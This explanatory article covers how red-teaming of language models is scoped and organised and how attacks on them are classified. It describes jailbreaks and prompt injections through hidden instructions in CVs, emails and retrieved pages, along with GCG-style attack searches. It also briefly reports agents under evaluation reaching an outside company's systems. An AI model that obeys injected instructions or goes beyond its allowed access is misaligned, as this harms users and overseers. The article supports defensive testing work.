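# Red-teaming language models: how tests are organised around attention, decoding and context

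## What red-teaming is and how a language model produces an answer

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it with permission to find failures so that its developers can fix them. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, usually with other software around them, and a red team may target either the model alone or the complete application. The failures it looks for include abusive replies, leaked private data and unauthorised payments.

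Definitions of red-teaming differ mainly in scope. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, defines it as any systematic search by dedicated people for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) also includes the repair, in which developers update the model to avoid the kinds of harmful output that testers probed for. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue for a still broader critical-thinking exercise that starts before the system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They criticise current practice as much narrower, because it concentrates on flaws in the model itself.

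### How it differs from a benchmark and a penetration test

A benchmark is a fixed list of inputs with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same list, so their scores can be compared. Red-teamers may start with a list, but they choose each new attempt based on what the target did last. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) draws on software engineering to compare running a benchmark to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering new bugs and writing tests that will catch them next time.

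Tests on fixed inputs and attacks by people can give different results for the same model. Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried a simple safety measure, placing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant ahead of the user's text. Their earlier tests on fixed inputs had shown this to be effective. But when people attacked freely, the models with the sample conversations were not significantly harder to break than the plain ones. Although this result covers only one safety measure on one family of models, it is a reason not to assume that a model with a good benchmark score will resist deliberate attacks.

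Many teams now automate their red-teaming attacks and report an attack success rate, the share of test cases that end in a defined failure. This makes red-teaming more like benchmarking, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes automated approaches as blurring the line between the two.

Penetration testing is an older, related practice from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as testing in which assessors work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. NIST defines a *red team exercise* more broadly, as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's mission or business processes. How AI red-teaming relates to either practice is still "being discovered", according to a source quoted in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

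A penetration tester usually knows when they have opened a file that should have stayed closed, but a language model's failure may be a paragraph of text, and somebody has to judge whether it counts. Ganguli and colleagues showed each tester two replies and asked which was more harmful, without defining "harmful". Because a language model can answer the same input differently on each run, the second reply also gave the tester another chance to catch a failure.

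Red-teaming does not prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it a pillar of AI risk assessment but notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from military exercises. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal term to the 1960s, when the US military used a red team to model Soviet behaviour. Computer security took up the practice in the same decade. Time-sharing had let several people use one computer at once, unseen by each other, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to get round the controls of early systems for the government. In 1972, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger's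 *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a US Air Force study panel found that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they attacked the controls of existing systems. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test classified systems. The practice later extended to chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist messages, and by 2022 two laboratories had published large red-teaming exercises on language models.

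The first came from DeepMind in February of that year. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while a second program, a classifier, flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word, because the model had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly. Perez and colleagues also cautioned that a run without failures is evidence only about the kind of inputs it contained.

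Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with language models and try to make them behave badly. The models came in three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The team published the resulting 38,961 attacks. Of the model types tested, only those trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning were harder to attack at larger sizes. Roughly 80% of the attacks came from about 50 of the workers, so the collection strongly reflects their habits.

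### One request, step by step

Suppose a museum has an assistant on its website, and a visitor types, "When do you open on Sunday? Please book two tickets." Several steps, or pipeline stages, take place between this message and the booking, and a failure can occur at any of them.

The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process before it answers. The visitor's sentence is only a small part of it. The museum's instructions come first (be polite, discuss only the museum), then perhaps a description of the booking tool, the earlier turns of the conversation, and a page of opening hours that a search component fetched from the website.

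Next, a program called a tokeniser splits the context into tokens, which are text fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name is often several. Each token has a number, and for each number the model stores a vector, which is a list of learned values. From this point on, the model works with a sequence of vectors instead of text.

Attention lets these vectors affect one another. At each position the model weighs the tokens so far and mixes in information from them in proportion. From the vector at each position it computes three others, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

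$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$ and $k_j$ the key at position $j$, where $j$ is $i$ itself or an earlier position. The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The number of components in each of these vectors is $d$, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. The function $\exp$ is the exponential, which makes every term positive. In the denominator, $m$ runs over all positions up to and including $i$, so that the weights add up to one. The model then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

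$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value at position $j$ and $o_i$ is the result for position $i$. In the museum's case, the position of "Sunday" in the question might put a large weight on the line for Sunday in the fetched page. A model performs many such calculations side by side, in units called heads, and repeats them through a stack of layers with other operations in between.

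At the end of the stack the model turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{\exp(z_w / T)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

The probability that token $w$ comes next is $p_w$, its score is $z_w$, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $u$ runs over every token in it. $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the model's operator can set. It changes how far apart the candidates' probabilities are, but not their order. Suppose the answer so far is "On Sunday we open at", and only three candidates matter: "11" with a score of 2, "10" with a score of 1 and "noon" with a score of 0. With these same scores, the correct "11" has a probability of about 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and only 51% at 2, where the assistant would give a wrong time on nearly half of its runs.

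Decoding turns these probabilities into text. The simplest rule takes the most probable token each time. Most chat applications instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Perez and colleagues used a common version, nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, 95% for their question-writing model. The model adds each chosen token to the end of the context, so it becomes part of the input for every later choice. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

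Many applications pass the finished text through a filter, either a list of rules or a second model, which can block or replace it before it reaches the visitor. To book tickets, the model has to use a tool. It writes a request in an agreed format, with the name of the booking function, the date and the number of tickets, and ordinary software recognises the format and places the order. The software then adds the confirmation to the context as text, and the model runs again to write the reply to the visitor.

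So the model itself only produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions. A test of the bare model can find a failure that the filter would have stopped, or miss one that appears only when a booking tool is connected. Verma and colleagues, who organise their catalogue of attacks by the access each one needs, therefore argue that red-teaming has to cover the whole application.

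### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the missing boundary

A jailbreak is an input or setting that makes a model give help its rules forbid. Typically, a user wants forbidden help, such as instructions for something dangerous, and finds a way to ask for it without being refused.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve it. Only the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong, uses the system. An injection is indirect when the text reaches the model this way, through a document, web page or tool result.

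An attacker can combine the two, but they call for different tests. Such a system is allowed to approve CVs, and no rule about dangerous content forbids it. The approval in the recruiter's case is wrong because of who ordered it, so a tester who looks only for harmful text in the output will miss the problem.

Opinions differ on how closely the second problem resembles older ones. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, describe prompt injection as similar to SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a reliable fix. The developer sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

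A language model offers no equivalent because nothing in the formulas above represents the author of a token. The museum's instructions, the visitor's question and the fetched page all enter the same sequence of vectors, and each supplies keys and values in the same way. The designers can't simply cut the page off from the answer, because the line about Sunday has to influence it. The model needs to use information from the page without following instructions in it, but the attention calculation does not separate the two.

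Chat applications commonly put special tokens between the parts of the context to mark where each comes from, and developers can train a model to prefer the operator's instructions to anything in a document (the instruction hierarchy). These measures help, but the learned preference only makes some continuations more probable than others, and an attacker can keep rephrasing until the model produces an unlikely one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and advises developers to set firm limits in ordinary software outside the model. For instance, the museum's booking code could refuse any order that the visitor has not confirmed with a click, whatever text the model has produced.

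## Setting the scope: goals, attackers, access and instructions to testers

Suppose the museum's developers have added that limit to their booking code, so no order goes through until the visitor clicks to confirm it. A red team could test whether the limit holds. It could also test whether the assistant insults visitors or reveals its instructions, but those tests would need different attacks and perhaps different testers. Before the first attack, the team and the system's owner have to agree on which harm concerns them, the exact target, the attacker to imitate, the testers' access, the rules of engagement and when testing stops.

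*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the five-part scheme that Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe an attack. The *system* is the complete model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the testers imitate. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* range from the broad stages of an attack to the steps that reproduce it. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that follows. In one example, a scammer (the actor) sends an email with hidden instructions (the technique) to somebody whose assistant (the system) summarises their mail. The model has trouble telling its operator's instructions from the text of an email (the weakness), so the summary contains a malicious link, and clicking it could install malware or leak data (the impact).

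The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, covers a whole project in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for comment. In planning, the team defines its objectives, assembles the necessary skills and sets the rules of engagement. During reconnaissance, it finds out what the target is, for example which family of models it runs on. The testers then map every point where somebody can reach or influence the system, and attack it. In the persistence phase, they check whether a successful attack outlasts the chat session, perhaps by corrupting an agent's memory. Finally, the team grades how severe the damage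 is, reports it, and turns each confirmed attack into a test for later versions. OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at runtime.

Microsoft's scheme describes a single attack, so it does not cover rules of engagement or retesting. Microsoft's red team identifies risks and leaves repairs to product teams, whereas OWASP makes remediation a separate phase. OWASP assesses impact in its sixth phase, when there is damage to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues list impact last in their scheme but recommend that planning start from it. A team can use both, with OWASP's phases as the timetable and Microsoft's five parts as the record of each attack.

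### The harm, the target and the attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues start from a possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because this makes findings more likely to matter in the real world. If the museum fears a flood of false bookings, the testers look first at the booking tool and then at every text that could influence a call to it. A team that starts from known jailbreaks might spend its week getting the assistant to swear, without testing the booking tool.

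The harm depends on the use as well as the model. A model poses much less risk when it helps people write stories than when it summarises patient records. The model's capabilities also matter. A small model that can't read an unusual text encoding doesn't need tests that rely on that encoding. But when Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. The team can leave out attacks whose result the owner would accept, as OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* suggests, but should keep them on file in case the use changes.

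The next step is to define the exact target. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. It also advises them to send attacks through the application rather than straight to the model, so that the test covers the application's filters. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has testers begin with diagrams of the system and the network. The testers trace where the model's output goes, since other software may run it as a database query or a command.

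Two of Microsoft's cases show what testers would miss with a narrow target. In one, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were inside an image. In the other, a video-processing application had an outdated software component that let an attacker upload a crafted file and possibly reach internal resources. This type of flaw has long been known in computer security and had nothing to do with the model.

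The team also writes a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and how much effort they can put in. The museum might consider a visitor with a browser, an outsider who can edit a page that the assistant fetches, and an employee who can change its instructions. Japan AISI's guide lists attackers, including contractors and administrators, who come in over the internet, from an office or from inside the data centre.

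Microsoft's actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. The red team tested how a chatbot responds to users in distress. It also asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, and ran each prompt 50 times to see which genders the model gave them. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when somebody has worked to get it. They note that most research on attacks and defences assumes a hostile user. A threat model with the same assumption would leave out the museum's ordinary visitors.

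### What each level of access permits

A tester with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (its learned parameters) and activations (the values it computes while producing an output). The tester can usually also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output.

Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, but people use the term for different things. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use it to mean a limited view of the model's internals, such as some activations or the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens). *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) likewise gives output probabilities as its example. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-,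 and Black-Box Access* (2026), by contrast, a grey-box investigator has the system prompts, logs, document stores and records of tool calls, but none of the model's internals. If the museum rents its model from an online service, its developers have grey-box access by this definition but only black-box access by Charnock and colleagues'. An agreement with testers should therefore list what access they will get to each component. Japan AISI recommends planning this way because a commercial model usually allows only black-box tests, while the owner can open up its own code completely.

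How much access a test needs depends on the pipeline stage. Tests of the context need the least, because anyone who can type to the assistant can change part of the context, and anyone who can edit a page the assistant fetches can change another part. To see the whole context as the model received it, however, a tester needs the application's logs.

Testers can control and inspect decoding only as far as the provider allows. A museum visitor can't change the temperature setting, but the museum's developers may be able to. If the service also returns probabilities, a tester can see that a forbidden word had a 2% chance of coming next, instead of waiting for it to appear in about one run out of fifty. Without access to settings or probabilities, testers can only repeat the request and count how often the word appears.

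Testing attention requires the most access. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ do not appear in the answer or the returned probabilities, so a tester needs access to the model's internal values to inspect them. For a closed model, this usually means that only the developer can do the work. Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise called *structured access*, in which an interface lets outsiders use some grey-box and white-box tools without giving them the model's weights.

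How much access outsiders should get is a matter of dispute. Charnock and colleagues, who write about tests for dangerous capabilities, argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, the dangers that exist but escape the test. It also has costs. Returned probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version without safety training. The paper proposes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it:

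- AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update.
- AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, might suit a large jump in capability.
- AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define. Access can also be limited in time. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

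Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, however, found that simple techniques often work as well as methods that compute gradients, and sometimes better. They were asking what real attackers would do to a commercial product, and those attackers rarely have access to gradients, whereas Charnock and colleagues want to know the worst that a model can do. Microsoft's approach is enough for the museum, but not for a company about to publish a model's weights, because every attacker will then have white-box access.

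### Rules of engagement and isolation

The rules of engagement set out what testers may do, to which systems, and whom they must tell. Testers need permission first, and whether they get it can affect the results. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models. None replied, so the team left those models out and worked mainly with open ones whose licences allow such tests.

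When an outside firm does the testing, Japan AISI recommends a contract that covers confidential information, subcontracting and liability. It also recommends that the parties agree on an escalation procedure before testing starts, so that a tester who comes across a real visitor's card details knows whom to call.

Rules for human testers often set limits on how far to go. In one exercise in Feffer and colleagues' review, security professionals were told to document that destructive actions were feasible without carrying them out. But automated attackers are commonly instructed to ignore ethical and legal limits, perhaps because the attacking model's safety training would otherwise make it refuse. A team that gives this instruction can hardly rely on the model to restrain itself, so the test environment has to impose the limits.

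Isolation means that nothing inside the test can affect anything outside it. The museum's test would run on a copy of the application with invented visitors, a dummy payment service and passwords that work nowhere else. The network would block every connection the test does not need, and the controls would sit where neither the target nor an automated attacker could change them. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

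Tests on a separate copy may give different results from tests on the live system. But attacks on the live system can slow it down for real users or set off its alarms, and if it learns from its users, it may also learn from the attacks. Japan AISI leaves the choice to the team. A reasonable compromise is a copy with the live system's model, instructions, filters and permissions, but with harmless substitutes for everything those permissions can reach.

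### Deciding when to stop

In Feffer and colleagues' review, time limits for human testers ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Automated attacks usually ended after a fixed number of queries or rounds, though some ran until they succeeded or stopped improving.

A time limit alone is a poor measure of what the team has tested, so OWASP AI Exchange asks teams to define a minimum coverage in advance and to report each untested area as a separate finding. Japan AISI adds that the team should decide beforehand what counts as success and how often to repeat each attack, because an attack that fails once may succeed later. The team also decides whether testers need only show that an attack is possible or must carry it out.

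Japan AISI warns that a real attacker may succeed where all of the testers' attacks failed, because testers have limited time and resources. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They aim to use repeated rounds of testing and repair to make an attack cost more than it could earn.

### How the wording of instructions changes the results

These decisions then become instructions for the testers, and Feffer and colleagues examined how much the wording of those instructions matters. They first reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen dimensions on which the instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how narrow a domain it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The others are the testers' expertise, the target, the limits on the testers' activity,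 their role, how success is judged, the format of reports, the time or queries available, whether testers work simultaneously, and their incentives.

Instructions to testers ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Ganguli and colleagues left harm undefined, while other teams listed categories of harm with criteria for each. The instructions for two exercises on the same system could have almost nothing in common.

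The researchers then varied the instructions in a simulation. They took five real texts, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, body and mind) at three levels of detail, producing 45 instruction sets. The lowest level named only the kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle level named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the highest added one specific harm within it.

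A single model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and refined them with a published algorithm. It made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models, and 20,812 of these attacks gave usable responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
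| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The pattern in the figures for detail, which favours either vague or very precise instructions, holds only for psychological harm. There, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% as detail increased, then rose to 22.7% at the highest level. For autonomy and physical harm, the rate only fell as the text became more specific, from 19.2% to 15.3% and from 14.6% to 12.5% respectively. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, naming a subtype of physical harm cut the rate from 13.9% to 5.1%. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to the model's refusals, which the broader requests had avoided.

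Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect. Long instructions had the highest rate in the table, but short ones did better after adjustment for the other factors. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it more material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the gaps in the table suggest, because nobody added examples to a text or took them out. Two of the five original texts had examples, and the split was the same for definitions, so any other difference between those texts could have produced the gaps.

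Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of the instructions with that of the choice of target. In their statistical model, a typical change of target shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31 and a typical change in the kind of harm by 1.24, so the kind of harm a team chose to test for mattered nearly as much as the model it tested. All the factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in outcomes. Success rates were higher when an unnamed frontier model replaced the attacker and lower when it served as the target, but the main patterns reappeared in both cases.

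If a team finds few failures of some kind, this may therefore reflect its instructions as well as the model. Feffer and colleagues think a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing what instructions the testers were given. Where publishing the exact instructions would be risky, they recommend describing them along the thirteen dimensions.

The simulation involved no people, although all five original texts were written for them. KAIST gave its 73-word text to participants with lived experience of stereotypes in Korea, who could draw on that experience in their attacks. GLM-4.7-Flash got only a rewritten version of that text. A model also doesn't get tired, work for a fee or ask the organiser what a sentence means, and it may react differently from a person. For instance, a definition of harm might help a crowdworker understand the task, but it could trigger an attacking model's own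 safety training and so lower the success rate.

People also differ from one another far more than repeated runs of one model are likely to. A small group of Ganguli and colleagues' workers produced most of the attacks, a pattern that a simulation with a single attacker cannot reproduce. Feffer and colleagues present their work as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them. To learn how a definition of harm affects human testers, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of them and compare what the two halves find.

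## Mapping weaknesses to pipeline stages and attack categories

Once a team has set its scope, it must choose which weaknesses to look for. The research literature contains thousands of named attacks, many of which are the same attack under different names. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 names for GCG, a method that searches automatically for a string of characters that makes a model comply. A good classification lets a team treat such duplicates as one attack and see gaps in its test plan more easily.

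No classification of attacks has become standard. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 classifications, with 1,488 categories in total. They sort attacks by goal, route of delivery, wording and several other properties, and many mix these properties. For a red team, the most useful distinctions are the pipeline stage where an attack enters, the attacker's goal and the defence that fails.

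### Stage, goal and failed defence

Verma and colleagues classify attacks by entry point and order them by the access each one needs:

- *Jailbreak attacks* need only the input box of the finished application. The category includes instructions that a user types to override the application's own.
- *Direct attacks* go through the model's programming interface, where an attacker may be able to change settings or work out probabilities.
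- *Infusion attacks* place instructions in material that the model reads, such as retrieved documents.
- *Inference-time attacks* interfere with the model's internal values, its tokeniser or its decoding while it runs.
- *Training-time attacks* corrupt the training data or the training process.

Another group covers systems that combine several models or tools. A team can work down the list until it reaches attacks that need more access than it has. The museum's developers, who rent their model, would stop after infusion attacks.

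An attack's category depends on the most access it needs at any point, including preparation. A GCG attacker needs an open model's internals to search for the attack string, but only an input box to use it against a closed chatbot. Verma and colleagues therefore discuss GCG under direct attacks and again under training-time attacks, but not under jailbreaks.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages instead: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. Natanzi and Tang argue that a word such as "poisoning" is too vague unless one also knows what the attacker has poisoned, because pretraining data, a document store, a tool's description and the assistant's memory each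 need a different defence. They describe seven kinds of attacker, from a user who can only send prompts to an insider who can read the logs and change the settings.

Sorting attacks by goal connects each one to the harm the owner fears. Verma and colleagues use four goals. An attacker may want to steal secrets such as the model's weights or instructions (confidentiality), obtain personal data (privacy), cause harmful or incorrect output (integrity), or make the service slow, expensive or unreachable (availability). Natanzi and Tang add safety, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means keeping the system within its user's intentions and its permissions.

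But testers cannot tell from a goal where to look. Suppose the museum's assistant reveals a visitor's address. The model may have memorised it in training, the search component may have fetched a file that this user should not see, or somebody may have left the address in the assistant's instructions. Natanzi and Tang point out that a defence against memorisation does not fix a search component with too much access. Verma and colleagues think that sorting by type of risk suits a policymaker who wants to know whether a model is ready better than a developer who has to find the point of failure.

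Sorting by failed defence is meant to help that developer. Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, define six groups by the defence that would have stopped the attack:

| Group | Defence that would stop the attack |
|---|---|
| Instructional | The model always ranks its operator's instructions correctly |
| Persuasion and deception | Safety training holds up against social manipulation |
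| Obfuscation | The model correctly decodes every disguised form of a text |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures work equally well for images, sound and text |
| Indirect injection | The model always separates outside data from the instructions of its operator and user |
| Model internals | Protection lies in the model's architecture, for example against leaks through side channels |

Damianakis and Psounis also link each of their categories to a defence, but they start from the text of a prompt injection. They keep the attacker's request fixed and identify six other parts of the text the attacker could change: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the imagined situation and the required form of the answer. For example, a message that imitates the operator's format changes the apparent source, and the matching defence is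 to mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text more firmly. They call six a working approximation and set out conditions for adding or merging categories.

### Why one attack has several labels

Verma and colleagues describe an experiment on a fictional food delivery service built with GPT-4. With simple typed requests, the experimenters got the service to disclose the descriptions of its internal functions. The service also passed the user's text to its database without checking it.

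Verma and colleagues class this attack as a jailbreak because the attackers needed only the input box. If they had tampered with the functions, it would have been a direct attack. In Natanzi and Tang's scheme, the damage belongs to the tool and agent execution stage. The attack targets the confidentiality of the function descriptions and the integrity of the database. The system lacked an ordinary software engineering defence, a check on the text before it reached the database.

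These labels are compatible because the stage describes where an attack happens, the goal describes what the attacker wants, and the defence describes what failed to stop it. One attack can involve two stages, since an instruction can enter through a document and do its damage through a tool. Natanzi and Tang therefore record five things about each attack: its stage, the security objective it threatens, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the layer of defence. A team that puts all of these in one list may count an attack twice, or cross off "data leaks" after testing only one way data can leak.

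### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP divide the ground

Security teams often have to report findings using the terms of a public framework. According to Damianakis and Psounis, NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's objective and capability. A visitor who tries to extract personal data would have the same objective as an outsider who edits a web page to extract it, but a different capability.

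ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines a tactic as the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack and a technique as the method for reaching it. By November 2025 the catalogue had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, along with case studies of real attacks. Because each tactic belongs to a stage, a team can use ATLAS to describe a whole attack step by step. MITRE (2026) is also developing software that re-enacts attacks, and its initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

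The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) updated in August, is a ranking of risks rather than a full taxonomy. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (a system with more power to act than is safe)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
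7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical indexes that many search components use)
10. Improper output handling

The list mixes several principles of classification. Prompt injection is a method of attack, information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault that makes other failures worse. A single incident can therefore involve all of the top three.

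For this edition, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in OWASP's announcement that the experts' ranking and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, which OWASP attributes to a "defense effect", according to the security company Invicti. The ranking therefore does not measure how often each failure happens. OWASP's guide lists the corresponding entries in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS, so a team can usually record a finding once and look up its equivalents in the other two.

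### An audit of 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues used their classification to find out which attacks public benchmarks don't test. They took 932 papers, published between 2023 and the first half of 2026, from a database of research on attacks against language models. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from these papers. After merging duplicates, they had 2,521 distinct attacks, which they grouped into 507 types.

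The papers contained no attack for 106 of the 507 types, which the researchers added from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker could do. Another 77 types are methods for finding attacks, such as GCG, rather than attacks. All 507 concern models already in use, and the researchers set aside a further 414 types that interfere with training.

A matrix then maps each type to four goals and the six failed defences. The goals come from STRIDE, a standard list of threats in software security. They are *safety bypass* (obtaining harmful output), *system and tool hijacking* (causing an unauthorised action), *information exfiltration* (stealing data) and *service disruption*. An attack that gets a model to write malicious code is a safety bypass, which a content filter may stop. If the model runs the code, the attack is hijacking, and defending against it calls for limits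 on what the model can do.

Finally, the researchers read the documentation of three main benchmarks and marked the cells that each one tests. HarmBench has 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent (1,054 test cases) and AgentDojo (629) test assistants that use tools. In the table below, each number is a count of attack types, and the letters H, I and A mark the cells that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test.

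| Goal | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the three benchmarks test at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if we exclude the two that HarmBench tests only partly. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells. None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption or model internals. Private test suites, which the audit did not include, may cover them.

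The service disruption row is empty partly because benchmarks that check only for harmful content would miss these attacks. One published attack, OverThink, made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. Another, ThinkTrap, cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. To detect such attacks, a team has to record token counts, response times and costs as well as the text of the answers.

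Iyer and colleagues say in the audit that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two, and only HarmBench is separate. One of those shared cells, data theft through indirect injection, contains no attack types. They describe this as a gap in the literature, although both benchmarks include such attacks. The sorting may have put thefts that use a tool under hijacking instead.

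### How reliable is the sorting?

Gemini also assigned about 95% of the attacks to their types. Experts reviewed 200 of these assignments and judged 92.0% correct (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%). Only 2 of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong main category. Accuracy was lowest for information disclosure, at 73% of 15 cases. An expert also read 13 papers to check the extraction. All 76 attacks that Gemini had extracted from them were genuine, but it had missed 9 others.

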